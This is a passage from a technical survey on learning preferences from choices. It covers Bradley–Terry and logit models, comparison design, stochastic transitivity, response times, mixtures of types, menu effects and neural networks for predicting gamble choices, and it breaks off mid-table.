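In the Bradley–Terry model, two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring option has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. In Thurstone's older model, each option's appeal varies around its score according to a normal distribution, and the person takes whichever option appeals more at the time. This gives slightly different probabilities, but the choice between the two models rarely matters. In simulations, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, found that Thurstone's model fits data from a Bradley–Terry model fairly well.

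Analysts usually fit these models by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose the listener compares each pair of three songs 20 times. She picks A over B, B over C, and A over C 14 times each. The table shows how many wins the Bradley–Terry model predicts under three sets of scores.

| | Observed | Scores 0, 0, 0 | Scores 1, 0, −1 | Scores 0.58, 0, −0.58 |
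|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 14 | 10 | 14.6 | 12.8 |
| B over C | 14 | 10 | 14.6 | 12.8 |
| A over C | 14 | 10 | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| Likelihood, relative to equal scores | – | 1 | 12 | 84 |

The last column has the highest likelihood of any set of scores. At the maximum, each song's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For example, A won 28 times, and the model predicts 12.8 + 15.2 = 28 wins. The likelihood has a single peak, so a computer can find it quickly even with thousands of songs.

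The best-fitting scores still don't predict 14 wins for any of the pairs. A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, so the model predicts 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C. This constraint also reduces the data needed. If the listener had never compared A with C, the model would predict from the other two pairs that she picks A over C 84% of the time.

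Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the overall level, and analysts usually fix it by making the scores sum to zero. Doubling every score, however, would raise the predicted 64% to 76%. Noisy choices therefore make it possible to estimate how large the gaps between options are, which error-free choices don't. But this depends on the assumed curve being right, and it requires some upsets. If A had won all 40 of its comparisons, raising its score would always increase the likelihood, so its best score would be infinite.

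### Which pairs to compare

If a listener compares rock songs only with rock songs and jazz only with jazz, the analyst could add 5 to every jazz score without changing any predicted choice. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe the data as a graph with a dot for each item and a line for each compared pair. The scores are identified only if the graph is connected, meaning a path of lines links every pair of dots.

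Some connected graphs give much more accurate estimates than others with the same number of comparisons. Suppose the analyst collects 39,600 comparisons among 100 songs that are all nearly tied. The table shows the typical error in the estimated gap between the two songs furthest apart in each graph.

| Design | Comparisons per pair used | Typical error in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every song against every other | 8 | 0.10 |
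| One song against each of the others | 400 | 0.14 |
| A chain, each song against the next | 400 | 1.0 |

In the chain, the estimated gap between the first and last songs is the sum of 99 estimated gaps, so their errors accumulate. An error of 1.0 is large, since it would change a 50% chance of winning to 73%.

For n items and N comparisons, Shah and colleagues prove that the total squared error in the scores is at most of order

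n / (λ₂N).

Here λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the share of comparisons that each pair receives. It is zero for a disconnected graph and small when few comparisons link one large part of the graph to another. For the three designs it is about 1/50, 1/99 and 1/100,000. The bound exaggerates the chain's disadvantage. It is about 2,000 times as large for the chain as for comparing every pair, but with nearly tied songs the chain's total squared error is only about 34 times as large.

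The graph matters much less for prediction. If the analyst measures error only on the pairs in the data, weighted by how often they appear, the average squared error in the gaps is of order n/N for any connected graph, so a chain is a good design for predicting choices between neighbors.

Shah and colleagues show that the error depends on n and N in the same way for numerical ratings as for comparisons, so the better method is the one with less noise in each answer.

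### Strong stochastic transitivity

Both models assume that one score per option explains every choice, but experiments have often contradicted this. For example, Ballinger and Wilcox rejected every curve they tried, but found that a weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, usually held. This condition requires the options to have an order such that if i ranks above j, then i is at least as likely as j to beat any third option.

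Suppose someone picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires her to pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity lowers this minimum to 60%, and weak stochastic transitivity lowers it to 50%. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the rate at about 78%.

Shah and colleagues give an example in which a buyer chooses between two of four cars at a time. Car 1 is the most comfortable and car 4 the least. If one car goes at least 10 kilometers further per liter than the other, she always takes it. Otherwise she usually takes the more comfortable car.

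| Cars compared | Kilometers per liter | Chance of taking the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 20 and 18 | 75% |
| 1 and 3 | 20 and 12 | 87.5% |
| 2 and 3 | 18 and 12 | 87.5% |
| 3 and 4 | 12 and 6 | 62.5% |
| 1 and 4 | 20 and 6 | 100% |
| 2 and 4 | 18 and 6 | 100% |

These probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but no model with one score per car fits them. Car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4, so s₁ − s₂ must be larger than s₃ − s₄. Adding s₂ − s₃ to both sides shows that s₁ − s₃ must be larger than s₂ − s₄. Car 1 should therefore beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but the table gives 87.5% for the first pair and 100% for the second. The argument works for any curve that never falls as the difference in scores rises. If more cars of these four types are added, the average error of the best one-score model stays above a fixed level, no matter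 how much data the analyst collects.

The class of strongly transitive probabilities is therefore much larger than any one-score class, but the data it needs grows at nearly the same rate with the number of items. Shah and colleagues study how well the probabilities for all pairs among n items can be estimated from one comparison of each pair. In the worst case, the average squared error of the best possible method is between order 1/n and order log²(n)/n, compared with order 1/n for the Bradley–Terry model. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, either class needs about n/ε comparisons to reach an average squared error of ε. The logarithmic factor can be large even for a small collection, since log²(n) is about 21 for 100 items, but it grows slowly.

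The larger class needs so little data because its probabilities can form relatively few patterns. If we arrange them in a table with the items in their true order, they rise along each row and fall down each column, so the boundary between the entries above and below 75% is a staircase. With 100 items there are at most about 9 × 10^58 staircases. The natural logarithm of that number is 136, compared with 364 for the number of possible orders and 3,431 for the number of arbitrary patterns. The data needed to learn both the order and the staircase grows roughly with the number of items, whereas the data needed to learn an arbitrary pattern grows with the number of pairs.

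Almost all of this advantage disappears under the two weaker conditions. For moderate stochastic transitivity, Shah and colleagues show this by numbering the items from best to worst and letting each odd-numbered item beat each even-numbered item below it with any probability from 50% to 100%. All other pairs are coin flips. Linking an odd item to an even one through a third item then always involves a coin flip, so the condition requires only that the better item win at least half the time. With 100 items, this leaves 1,275 probabilities free to vary, and one comparison of each pair reveals little about any of them. The average error doesn't shrink as n grows, just as with no assumption at all. To reduce it, the analyst has to repeat the comparisons, and needs about n²/ε in total instead of n/ε.

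The strength of an assumption is a poor guide to how much data it saves. Weakening Bradley–Terry to strong stochastic transitivity allows for the car buyer's choices and increases the data needed by at most a logarithmic factor. Weakening the assumption further, to moderate stochastic transitivity, can multiply the data needed by the number of items.

This is true for estimating probabilities, but weak stochastic transitivity is enough if the analyst only wants to predict choices. Under that condition, a single ranking places the option that wins more often in each pair above the other. The bound for rankings with noisy choices therefore applies, and about n/ε² comparisons are enough to predict choices almost as well as possible.

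### The cost in computation

A computer can fit the Bradley–Terry model in seconds. For strong stochastic transitivity, the method that achieves the log²(n)/n error has to find the best of all n! possible orders, and Shah and colleagues suspect that no fast algorithm can do this.

Singular value thresholding is a faster method. It breaks the table of results into layers, where each entry in a layer is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Noise spreads thinly across all the layers, so the analyst keeps only the strongest ones. Its error is of order 1/√n and no better. With 10,000 items, 1/√n is 1%, while 1/n is 0.01%.

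Choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices can also fail, even though Chambers and colleagues proved a similar estimator consistent under their assumptions. Suppose songs in a top group always beat songs in a bottom group, songs in a middle group beat the bottom group 75% of the time, and the top and middle groups split their comparisons evenly. The results against the bottom group show that the top group belongs above the middle one. But this method orders those two groups using only their direct comparisons, which are coin flips, so it is as likely to reverse them as to get them right.

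*Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* (2018) gives a fast algorithm with a lower error, about n^(−3/4), or 0.1% with 10,000 items. *Towards Optimal Estimation of Bivariate Isotonic Matrices with Unknown Permutations* (2018) extends the analysis to tables of any shape and any sample size. *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2025) reports that researchers have closed only part of the gap for strong stochastic transitivity, and have conjectured that fast algorithms can't close it completely.

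The same conjecture turned out to be false for a more general problem. Suppose n experts each answer n questions, and better experts are more likely to be right on every question, but the questions follow no particular order. *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (2023) gives a fast algorithm whose error is, up to logarithmic factors, as low as any method can achieve. With one answer per expert and question, the error in the probabilities is about n^(−2/3), or 0.2% with 10,000 experts and 10,000 questions. This richer class does need substantially more data.

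### Ranking when the analyst chooses each comparison

An analyst who wants only a ranking doesn't need any of these models and can instead order items by their share of wins, meaning the chance that an item beats another chosen at random. Under Bradley–Terry, Thurstone or strong stochastic transitivity, this gives the same order as the model.

Ranking songs accurately takes more comparisons when their win shares are closer together. Suppose the win shares of 100 songs are evenly spaced from about 25% to 75%, so neighbors differ by half a percentage point. After one comparison of every pair, a song's observed share is typically off by 5 points, or ten places in the ranking. After 100 comparisons of every pair, it is typically off by half a point, or one place.

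Gao (2019), in *Phase Transitions in Approximate Ranking*, shows that the remaining errors then start to disappear much faster. Positions are whole numbers, so once the typical error is below about half a place, rounding corrects most of it. For these songs, that happens at about 400 comparisons per pair. Gao's threshold for getting the whole order right is about 1,800 per pair, or 9 million in total.

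Heckel and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by choosing them as the results come in. To find the top ten songs, their algorithm repeatedly compares each undecided song with a random opponent. It stops testing a song once its share of wins places it clearly inside or outside the top ten, so most of the comparisons go to songs near the boundary. For the evenly spaced songs, this takes about 130,000 comparisons instead of the 4 million needed when the analyst fixes the design in advance (both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors). This method would save much less on a complete ranking of these songs, because every song has neighbors that are hard to separate from it.

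The algorithm assumes nothing about how the probabilities are related. Heckel and colleagues prove that knowing the Bradley–Terry model is true reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that no pair has a nearly certain winner. For any possible set of win shares, there is a Bradley–Terry model with exactly those shares, and ranking the items under that model takes about as many comparisons as ranking them without assuming it.

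When outcomes are nearly certain, the Bradley–Terry model can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Ranking n items becomes ordinary sorting, which takes about n log n comparisons, whereas counting wins against random opponents takes about n² log n. In simulations with ten items, two algorithms designed for models like Bradley–Terry beat the general algorithm when the outcome for the most lopsided pair was close to certain, but otherwise did no better.

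Relying on the Bradley–Terry model is also risky. When Heckel and colleagues replaced a fraction of its probabilities with random numbers, the two specialized algorithms needed many more comparisons and often picked the wrong item as best, while the general algorithm kept working.

An analyst can test the model before relying on it. In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) show that with k comparisons of every pair among n items, the smallest typical departure from the model that a test can reliably detect is of order 1/√(nk). For 100 songs and four comparisons per pair, that is about 5 percentage points, ignoring the constant factor. They also show that a departure of order 1/√n can be enough to make the Bradley–Terry ranking differ from the ranking by share of wins. A departure that changes the ranking may therefore be hard to detect with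 only a few comparisons per pair, and more comparisons make detection easier.

### Response times

A listener who picks A over B instantly probably has a stronger preference than one who hesitates. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold for one option. The average rate of accumulation, called the drift, is the difference between the options' scores. Stronger preferences therefore lead to faster and more consistent choices.

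Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version with thresholds at 1 and −1. If the difference in scores is μ, the person chooses the better option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2μ)) and takes tanh(μ)/μ units of time on average. Ignoring the times leaves the Bradley–Terry model, with scores twice as large. With the times, the analyst can calculate μ by coding each choice as 1 or −1 and dividing the average choice by the average time.

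The last column of the table applies their formulas to a single pair. It shows the number of choices the analyst needs without the times, divided by the number needed to estimate μ equally well with them.

| Difference μ | Takes the better option | Average time | Extra choices needed without times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 | 1.0 times |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 times |
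| 6 | 99.9994% | 0.17 | 6,800 times |

Whether μ is 3 or 6, the person almost always makes the same choice, so an analyst who sees only choices must rely on rare mistakes to tell the two cases apart. The average response times differ by a factor of two, which is easy to detect. This is why Sawarni and colleagues find that error grows exponentially with the size of the scores when only choices are used, but only polynomially when response times are added. For a 55% preference, response times add almost no information, so they barely reduce the 600 choices needed to settle a close pair.

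Their experiments can't show how well this works with people, because they simulated the response times from the same model they used for estimation. Even in the experiment with real images, a scoring model generated both the choices and the times. The method also assumes that everyone has the same scores, whereas *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each person their own.

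*ResponseRank* (2025) cites findings that, in real choices, response times often correlate with the utility differences that models learn from choices alone. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) developed an estimator that works for the drift-diffusion model and other models of how people decide. They tested it on an experiment in which people chose between payments at different times. For each subject, they fitted the drift-diffusion model to 100 choices and their response times, then used it to predict 40 other choices. The predictions were wrong 6% of the time on average, and were more accurate than those of a model fitted to choices alone.

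Including response times also made the subjects' estimated preferences more patient. Echenique and colleagues argue that these estimates are more credible because including response times also improved predictions. They prove that, for the drift-diffusion model with linear utility, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of choices. When the Bradley–Terry model is correct, estimates from choices alone improve at the same rate, so response times reduce the constant that multiplies 1/N. The size of that reduction depends on how lopsided the choices are.

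## What if people differ, or the menu changes the choice?

Most of the models so far describe one person choosing between two options, but records from shops and apps usually combine the choices of many people, each choosing from a menu of several options.

Economists usually describe such records with random utility models. Each chooser's utilities for the options are drawn at random from a distribution, and the chooser takes the option on the menu with the highest utility. The randomness can represent differences between people or one person's changing moods, and an analyst who sees only one choice from each person can't tell which.

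The most widely used random utility model is the multinomial logit, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to menus of any size. Each option i has a positive weight wᵢ (the exponential of its score), and the probability of choosing it from a menu S is

P(i from S) = wᵢ / (sum of wⱼ over all options j in S).

The odds between two options are therefore wᵢ/wⱼ, whatever else is on the menu. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It greatly reduces the data needed, because n − 1 numbers predict the choices from every menu drawn from n options. But the assumption fails when some options are close substitutes. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented example about soft drinks, part of which is shown here.

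| Menu | Pepsi | Coke | 7-Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepsi, Coke | 98% | 2% | – |
| Pepsi, 7-Up | 50% | – | 50% |
| Coke, 7-Up | – | 50% | 50% |
| Pepsi, Coke, 7-Up | 49% | 1% | 50% |

The two middle rows imply that all three drinks have the same weight. The logit would then predict an even split between Pepsi and Coke, and a one-third share for each drink on the full menu. In the table, adding Pepsi changes the odds of Coke against 7-Up from 1:1 to 1:50.

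Zhang and colleagues interpret this as Pepsi's presence making Coke less attractive, but the same numbers can arise when nobody's preferences depend on the menu. Suppose half of the buyers prefer any cola to 7-Up, the other half prefer 7-Up to any cola, and 98% of each half prefer Pepsi to Coke. These rankings produce every number in the table. When the logit fails, the analyst can let preferences differ between people or let utilities depend on the menu, and the choices may not show which is right.

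### Two populations that give the same answers

A mixture of logits lets people differ by dividing them into types, each with its own weights. McFadden and Train showed that such mixtures can approximate any random utility model as closely as we like. Recovering the types from choices is much harder, and sometimes impossible.

*Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) describes two populations with different preferences over four items. We can take the items to be coffee and tea, each with or without sugar.

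| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the people | Sweet coffee > plain coffee > sweet tea > plain tea | Plain coffee > sweet coffee > sweet tea > plain tea |
| The other half | Plain coffee > sweet coffee > plain tea > sweet tea | Sweet coffee > plain coffee > plain tea > sweet tea |

Suppose a café sells coffee and tea, each sweet or plain, and asks each customer a single question about two or three of these four drinks. Everyone in population 1 wants sugar in both coffee and tea or in neither, while everyone in population 2 wants it in exactly one. In both populations, half prefer their coffee sweet, half prefer their tea sweet, and everyone prefers any coffee to any tea. Each possible answer is then equally common in the two populations, even if customers rank three drinks. Choices from all four drinks also match, since half of each population takes sweet coffee and half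 takes plain coffee. The café therefore can't tell which population it serves, however many customers it asks.

The café could tell the two populations apart by asking each customer both questions, as long as it knows which answers came from the same person. In population 1, everyone who chooses sweet coffee over plain also chooses sweet tea over plain, while in population 2 nobody who chooses sweet coffee chooses sweet tea.

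With more items, even unlimited data on every menu leaves most of the distribution over rankings undetermined. A menu of k items gives k − 1 independent shares, because the shares add up to 100%. Across all menus drawn from n items, that makes n2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2ⁿ + 1 independent numbers. Ten items give 4,097 independent numbers but have 3,628,800 possible rankings. The data can determine how common each ranking is only if the analyst allows at most 4,098 rankings, or about 0.1% of the total. Chambers and Turansick (2024) show that this fraction approaches zero as the number of items grows.

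Basu (2019) studied how to recover a distribution over preferences that all belong to a class of finite VC dimension. If the analyst sees one answer per person, a finite dimension isn't enough on its own, because rankings of the café's four drinks have a dimension of only 3 and their distribution still can't be recovered. A finite dimension is enough, however, to predict the population's choices between pairs. Allowing any mixture of preferences in a class doesn't raise its Rademacher complexity, because a mixture's predictions are averages, and an average can't match coin flips better than the best preference in it. For a class of dimension d, about d/ε² choices therefore suffice to predict the shares almost as well as the best mixture could, which is the same rate as for one person who makes mistakes.

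### When can the types be found?

The café's two populations are a special case. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is generically identifiable if there are at least five items. "Generically" means that parameters drawn at random have zero probability of being an exception.

Pairwise choices among four items aren't enough because there are more unknowns than equations. Each of the two types has n − 1 free scores, and the proportion of people in each type adds one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. Four items have seven unknowns but only six pairs, while five items have nine unknowns and ten pairs. With menus of three, four items are enough, because the four possible menus give two free shares each, or eight in total. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so the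 proof also needs algebraic geometry.

An identifiable mixture can still take an enormous amount of data to learn. Suppose two types are equally common, and the gap between the scores of two songs is 1.5 for one type and 0.5 for the other. Overall, people choose the higher-scoring song 72.0% of the time, compared with 73.1% if everyone had a gap of 1. When two types are similar, halving the difference between them cuts this discrepancy to about a quarter, so detecting it takes about 16 times as many choices.

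Recovering the weights also depends on the size of the menus. Chierichetti and colleagues showed that, for two equally common types, menus of two and three items always determine both sets of weights. *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Tang, 2020) allows one type to be more common than the other. Its method uses menus with all n items or all but one, and its bound on the number of choices is of order n³/ε², where ε is the relative error in the weights. For 100 items and an error of 10%, that is 100 million choices, ignoring constants.

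A rough calculation shows why the number is so large. If 100 items are about equally popular, each has a share of about 1%. Removing one raises the share of each remaining item by only about 0.01 percentage points, and the analyst has to learn about the types from small differences in these gains. Measuring a 1% share to within 0.01 points takes about a million (100³) choices.

Tang also assumes that the analyst knows how common each type is, and that mixtures over some fixed number of items are always identifiable. He supports the second assumption with numerical experiments but doesn't prove it.

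Oh and Shah instead use several answers from each person and measure how often answers to two or three different questions occur together, which is the information the café needed. With r types and n items, their method needs about r^3.5 × n³ × (log n)⁴ people who each answer a few questions. The types must differ enough, and r must be far below n^(2/7). For 100 items, n^(2/7) is 3.7, so the guarantee barely covers two types.

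Describing options by their features reduces the number of unknowns. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) proves that mixtures of two types with features are also generically identifiable under certain conditions. But features can introduce ambiguity, even with a single type. In one example, the more expensive of two cars has better fuel economy. A weight of −1 on price and 8/3 on fuel economy predicts exactly the same choices as a weight of 1 on price and 0 on fuel economy, so the choices don't reveal whether people like or dislike high prices. To find out, the analyst would need data on a car with a different combination of price and fuel economy.

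### What does one score mean for a mixed population?

Analysts often ignore differences between people and fit one score per option to everyone's comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that the resulting scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it.

When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives higher scores to options with more wins. An option's wins across the population are proportional to its Borda points, so the model ranks options by their Borda points.

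Suppose 60% of people rank three options A > B > C, and 40% rank them B > C > A. If first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0, the average is 1.2 points for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. B gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer A to B. The fitted model predicts that people choose A over B only 42% of the time.

The result also depends on which comparisons the analyst collects. Without C, A would rank above B. With C in the data, B ranks above A because everyone prefers B to C, while 40% of people prefer C to A. Adding a weak option can therefore reverse the order of two stronger ones without anyone changing their mind.

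*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide distribution can indicate that people disagree about an option, which a single score would not show.

### Pooling data across people

Giving each person their own scores avoids this problem but requires far more data per person. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) uses 311,089 transaction records from 23,721 customers of a Taiwanese wine retailer, or about 13 per customer. That is far too few to rank every kind of wine separately for each customer.

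Their model pools the data. It describes each wine category by its region, grape and price tier, plus a few hidden traits, and gives each customer a weight on each trait. The analyst estimates these unnamed hidden traits from which categories the same customers buy.

Suppose there are 1,000 categories and ten traits. Rankings of 1,000 categories have a VC dimension of 999. Once the traits are known, a new customer's ranking depends on ten weights, so the dimension is at most 10, and learning that customer's preference takes roughly a hundredth as many choices. Estimating the traits also takes data, but every customer contributes to it. The reduction in data depends on a few traits being enough to describe how tastes differ.

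Chen and colleagues tested the model by having it recommend categories that each customer hadn't bought before. Recall is the share of a customer's new categories that appear in a list of ten recommendations, and precision is how often a single recommendation is right.

| Method | Recall, ten recommendations | Precision, one recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular categories | 7.6% | 3.0% |
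| Region, grape and price only | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Hidden traits only | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Full model | 9.1% | 4.1% |

The full model beats the popularity list, but either half alone does much worse. These data are also weak evidence of preference, because Chen and colleagues count a customer as preferring every category she bought to every category she didn't buy, including those she never saw.

They try to correct for this by giving more weight to comparisons that are less likely to be observed, but they estimate that likelihood from the same purchases. A wine that everyone saw and disliked has the same purchase record as one that nobody saw, so the correction can't reliably separate taste from exposure.

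### When the menu really does change the choice

Some choice patterns rule out fixed preferences, however much people differ. *Consideration Circuits* (Xiao and Jia, 2026) gives an example in which two items each have a 50% share, and adding a third item that is worse than the second in every respect raises the second item's share to 60%. Experimenters have observed this decoy effect since 1982. No random utility model can produce it, because in such a model anyone who takes the second item from the larger menu would also take it from the smaller one.

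In an even more extreme form of the compromise effect, an item loses to each of two others in a direct comparison but wins when all three are available. In a random utility model, the item's share of the full menu can't exceed its share of either pair, so the model's predictions must be wrong at least half the time on one of these menus.

A fully general model would let each option's utility depend on the whole menu. Zhang and colleagues write this utility as the sum of the option's own appeal, the effect of each other option on the menu, and the joint effects of pairs, triples and larger groups of those options. A term's order is the number of other options it involves. In the soft drinks example, a first-order term lowers Coke's utility relative to 7-Up by about 3.9 (the natural logarithm of 50) when Pepsi is present.

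| Highest order allowed | Terms, 10 options | Terms, 20 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (logit) | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 460 | 3,820 |
| No limit | 5,120 | 10,485,760 |

Some of these terms are redundant, because adding the same amount to every utility on a menu doesn't change the choice. For 20 options with no limit on the order, that removes one term for each of the 1,048,575 menus and leaves about 9.4 million. With so many unknowns, choices from one menu can't be used to predict choices from any other. Limiting the order to 1 or 2 keeps the number of terms manageable and makes it possible to predict choices from new menus.

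DeepHalo is a neural network that lets the analyst set this limit. It converts each option's features into a list of numbers, averages the lists over the menu, and uses the average to adjust each option's list. In the basic version, each additional adjustment layer raises the highest order by one. The network uses the same parameters for every option, so the parameter count doesn't have to grow with the number of options.

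Zhang and colleagues tested DeepHalo on 3,157 shopping trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people chose among up to eight ways to travel. They measured error by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. On held-out trips, the error was 1.726 for the logit, 1.569 for a model with first-order effects, and 1.526 for DeepHalo, so most of the gain came from first-order effects. On the data used for fitting, DeepHalo did almost as well with only second-order effects (1.534) as with no limit (1.533).

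They also fitted DeepHalo to 1.24 million simulated choices from menus of 15 options, and found that deeper networks fitted better. But the simulation drew each menu's probabilities independently, so choices from one menu gave no information about another. The result shows that the network can represent complicated menu effects, but not that it can learn them from a realistic number of choices.

### Choosing in stages

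Consideration circuits explain menu effects by modeling choice in stages. Several logit units, each with its own tastes, assign probabilities to the items on the menu. Each unit uses its probabilities to average the items' features, and a final logit unit chooses among these averages. In the decoy example, one unit gives more probability to the first item and another gives more to the second. The first unit gives the decoy about 12% of its probability, which worsens its average, so the final unit puts more weight on the second unit's average.

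Adding a stage can make a pattern much easier to represent. For the compromise effect, Xiao and Jia prove that a circuit with two stages needs taste weights of order ln(1/ε)/ε to reach an error of ε, while one with three stages needs weights of order only ln(1/ε). At an error of 1%, these are about 460 and 4.6, ignoring constants. The result covers the size of the weights, not the number of choices needed to find them.

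Xiao and Jia compared their circuits with other models on four sets of travel choices. The table gives the error on held-out data.

| Data | Logit | Mixture of logits | Best circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area, work trips | 0.830 | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| Bay Area, shopping trips | 1.589 | 1.567 | 1.564 |
| Swissmetro | 0.809 | 0.752 | 0.727 |
| ModeCanada | 0.630 | 0.593 | 0.559 |

A mixture of logits has no menu effects, yet it achieves about 40% to 90% of the circuits' improvement over the logit. For shopping trips, the remaining difference is no larger than the typical variation between repeated fits of the circuit. Differences between people could therefore explain much of what looks like a menu effect. The remaining improvement doesn't prove that there are menu effects, because circuits can also represent differences between people that the fitted mixtures miss.

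The logit's error for shopping trips is also much lower here (1.589) than in Zhang and colleagues' test (1.726). The two papers may have prepared or split the data differently, but DeepHalo's large advantage over the logit may be partly due to a weak baseline.

The same concern applies to hotel searches on Expedia. In Zhang and colleagues' test, DeepHalo had an error of 2.526, compared with 2.624 for the logit. Xiao and Jia used different features, trained the models on earlier searches and tested them on later ones. In their test, DeepHalo's error was 2.959, worse than the logit's 2.657, while a circuit with 503 parameters had an error of 2.598. On searches from Trivago, which changed less over time, DeepHalo's error was 2.414, better than the circuit's 2.433 and the logit's 2.640.

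DeepHalo's size alone doesn't explain why it did worse than the logit on Expedia. When Xiao and Jia reduced it from about 200,000 parameters to about 1,500, it still did worse. They also found that circuits with 44,000 parameters did about as well as small ones.

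## How much data do neural networks need to learn how people choose?

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed function to that sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the data.

A network with enough units can match any data. Suppose 12 numbers describe a choice between two gambles, and the analyst wants to predict the share of people who take the first one. A single unit can combine the 12 numbers into a position on a line, so that each problem has its own position. Each unit in the next layer has three weights and can add one bend to a curve along that line. A curve with as many bends as problems can pass through any set of observed shares. A network of this kind with 10,000 weights can fit any answers to about 3,300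 problems, so its VC dimension is at least that large.

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the largest earlier dataset on choices between gambles had fewer than 300 problems. For a network with a VC dimension of 3,300 and an ε of 10%, the bound for noisy choices is 330,000 choices, leaving out the constant. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for a network of this size trained on a few hundred problems. In practice, such networks predict well after training on about 10,000 problems, and a few hundred can be enough if the analyst starts from a good psychological theory.

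### What the worst-case bounds leave out

A VC bound has to hold for every pattern of choices, including implausible ones where people's preference for a gamble depends on whether its top prize is an even number of cents. Real choices are more regular. If most people prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100, most will also prefer a sure $41, so each answer helps predict choices in similar problems.

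The bound also covers every set of weights that fits the data, but training reaches only some of them. Training usually starts with small random weights and changes them in small steps, which tends to produce a smooth curve before a jagged one. Analysts often add restrictions, such as penalizing large weights or randomly switching off units during training so that the output can't depend too much on any one unit. Such restrictions can lower the Rademacher complexity without changing the number of weights.

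These arguments explain why a network might do well with little data, but they don't give a sample size, because the analyst doesn't know in advance how much regularity there is in people's choices. The best evidence on sample size comes from experiments.

### Starting from a psychological theory

In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues trained networks to predict the share of people who choose each of two gambles. They measured error as the average squared difference between predicted and observed shares, so an error of 0.01 means that predictions typically miss by about 10 percentage points.

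On a 2015 competition dataset of 90 problems, a network trained only on descriptions of the gambles had an error of 0.074, a typical miss of 27 points. A psychological model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) had an error of 0.0099. In BEAST, people compare the gambles' average payoffs but also imagine a few possible outcomes, sometimes in biased ways, such as expecting the worst or treating all outcomes as equally likely. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* explains that BEAST makes a prediction by simulating 4,000 people who differ in traits such as how many outcomes they imagine.

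Bourgin and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used BEAST to predict the shares for about 100,000 invented problems, trained a network to reproduce those predictions, and then adjusted its weights in very small steps to fit the real choices. This reduced the error to 0.0053. The simulated choices contain no information about people beyond what is in BEAST, but they let the network start close to a good theory and use the real data to correct it.

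A dataset of 90 problems is too small to compare models reliably, so the team collected choices13k, which contains 242,879 answers to 13,006 problems from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The team trained networks on up to 80% of the problems and tested them on the rest. The table shows how much starting from BEAST reduced the error compared with starting from random weights.

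| Training problems | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| 104 | 0.023 |
| 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 10,400 | 0.00002 |

When trained on 104 problems, the network that started from random weights had an error of 0.039, and the one that started from BEAST had an error of 0.016. With all 10,400 problems, both had an error of about 0.0095, so starting from BEAST gave almost no advantage.

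The best network had fewer than 10,000 weights and an error of 0.0091, compared with 0.0103 for a network with about 100,000 weights. With a suitable architecture, a network that large could memorize the answers to every problem in the dataset, yet this one's predictions for new problems typically missed by only 10 percentage points. The smaller network's advantage suggests that restricting a model helps even with 10,000 problems.

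### How accuracy grows with flexibility and data

Peterson and colleagues built several classes of theories into neural networks and compared them using 9,831 problems. In the expected utility class, the network can learn any utility function for money but uses the stated probabilities unchanged. In the prospect theory class, it can also learn how people distort probabilities. The unconstrained network takes in both gambles at once and can combine the numbers in any way. The table shows how often each network correctly predicted which gamble most people would take, on about 1,000 problems that weren't in the training data.

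| Class | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|
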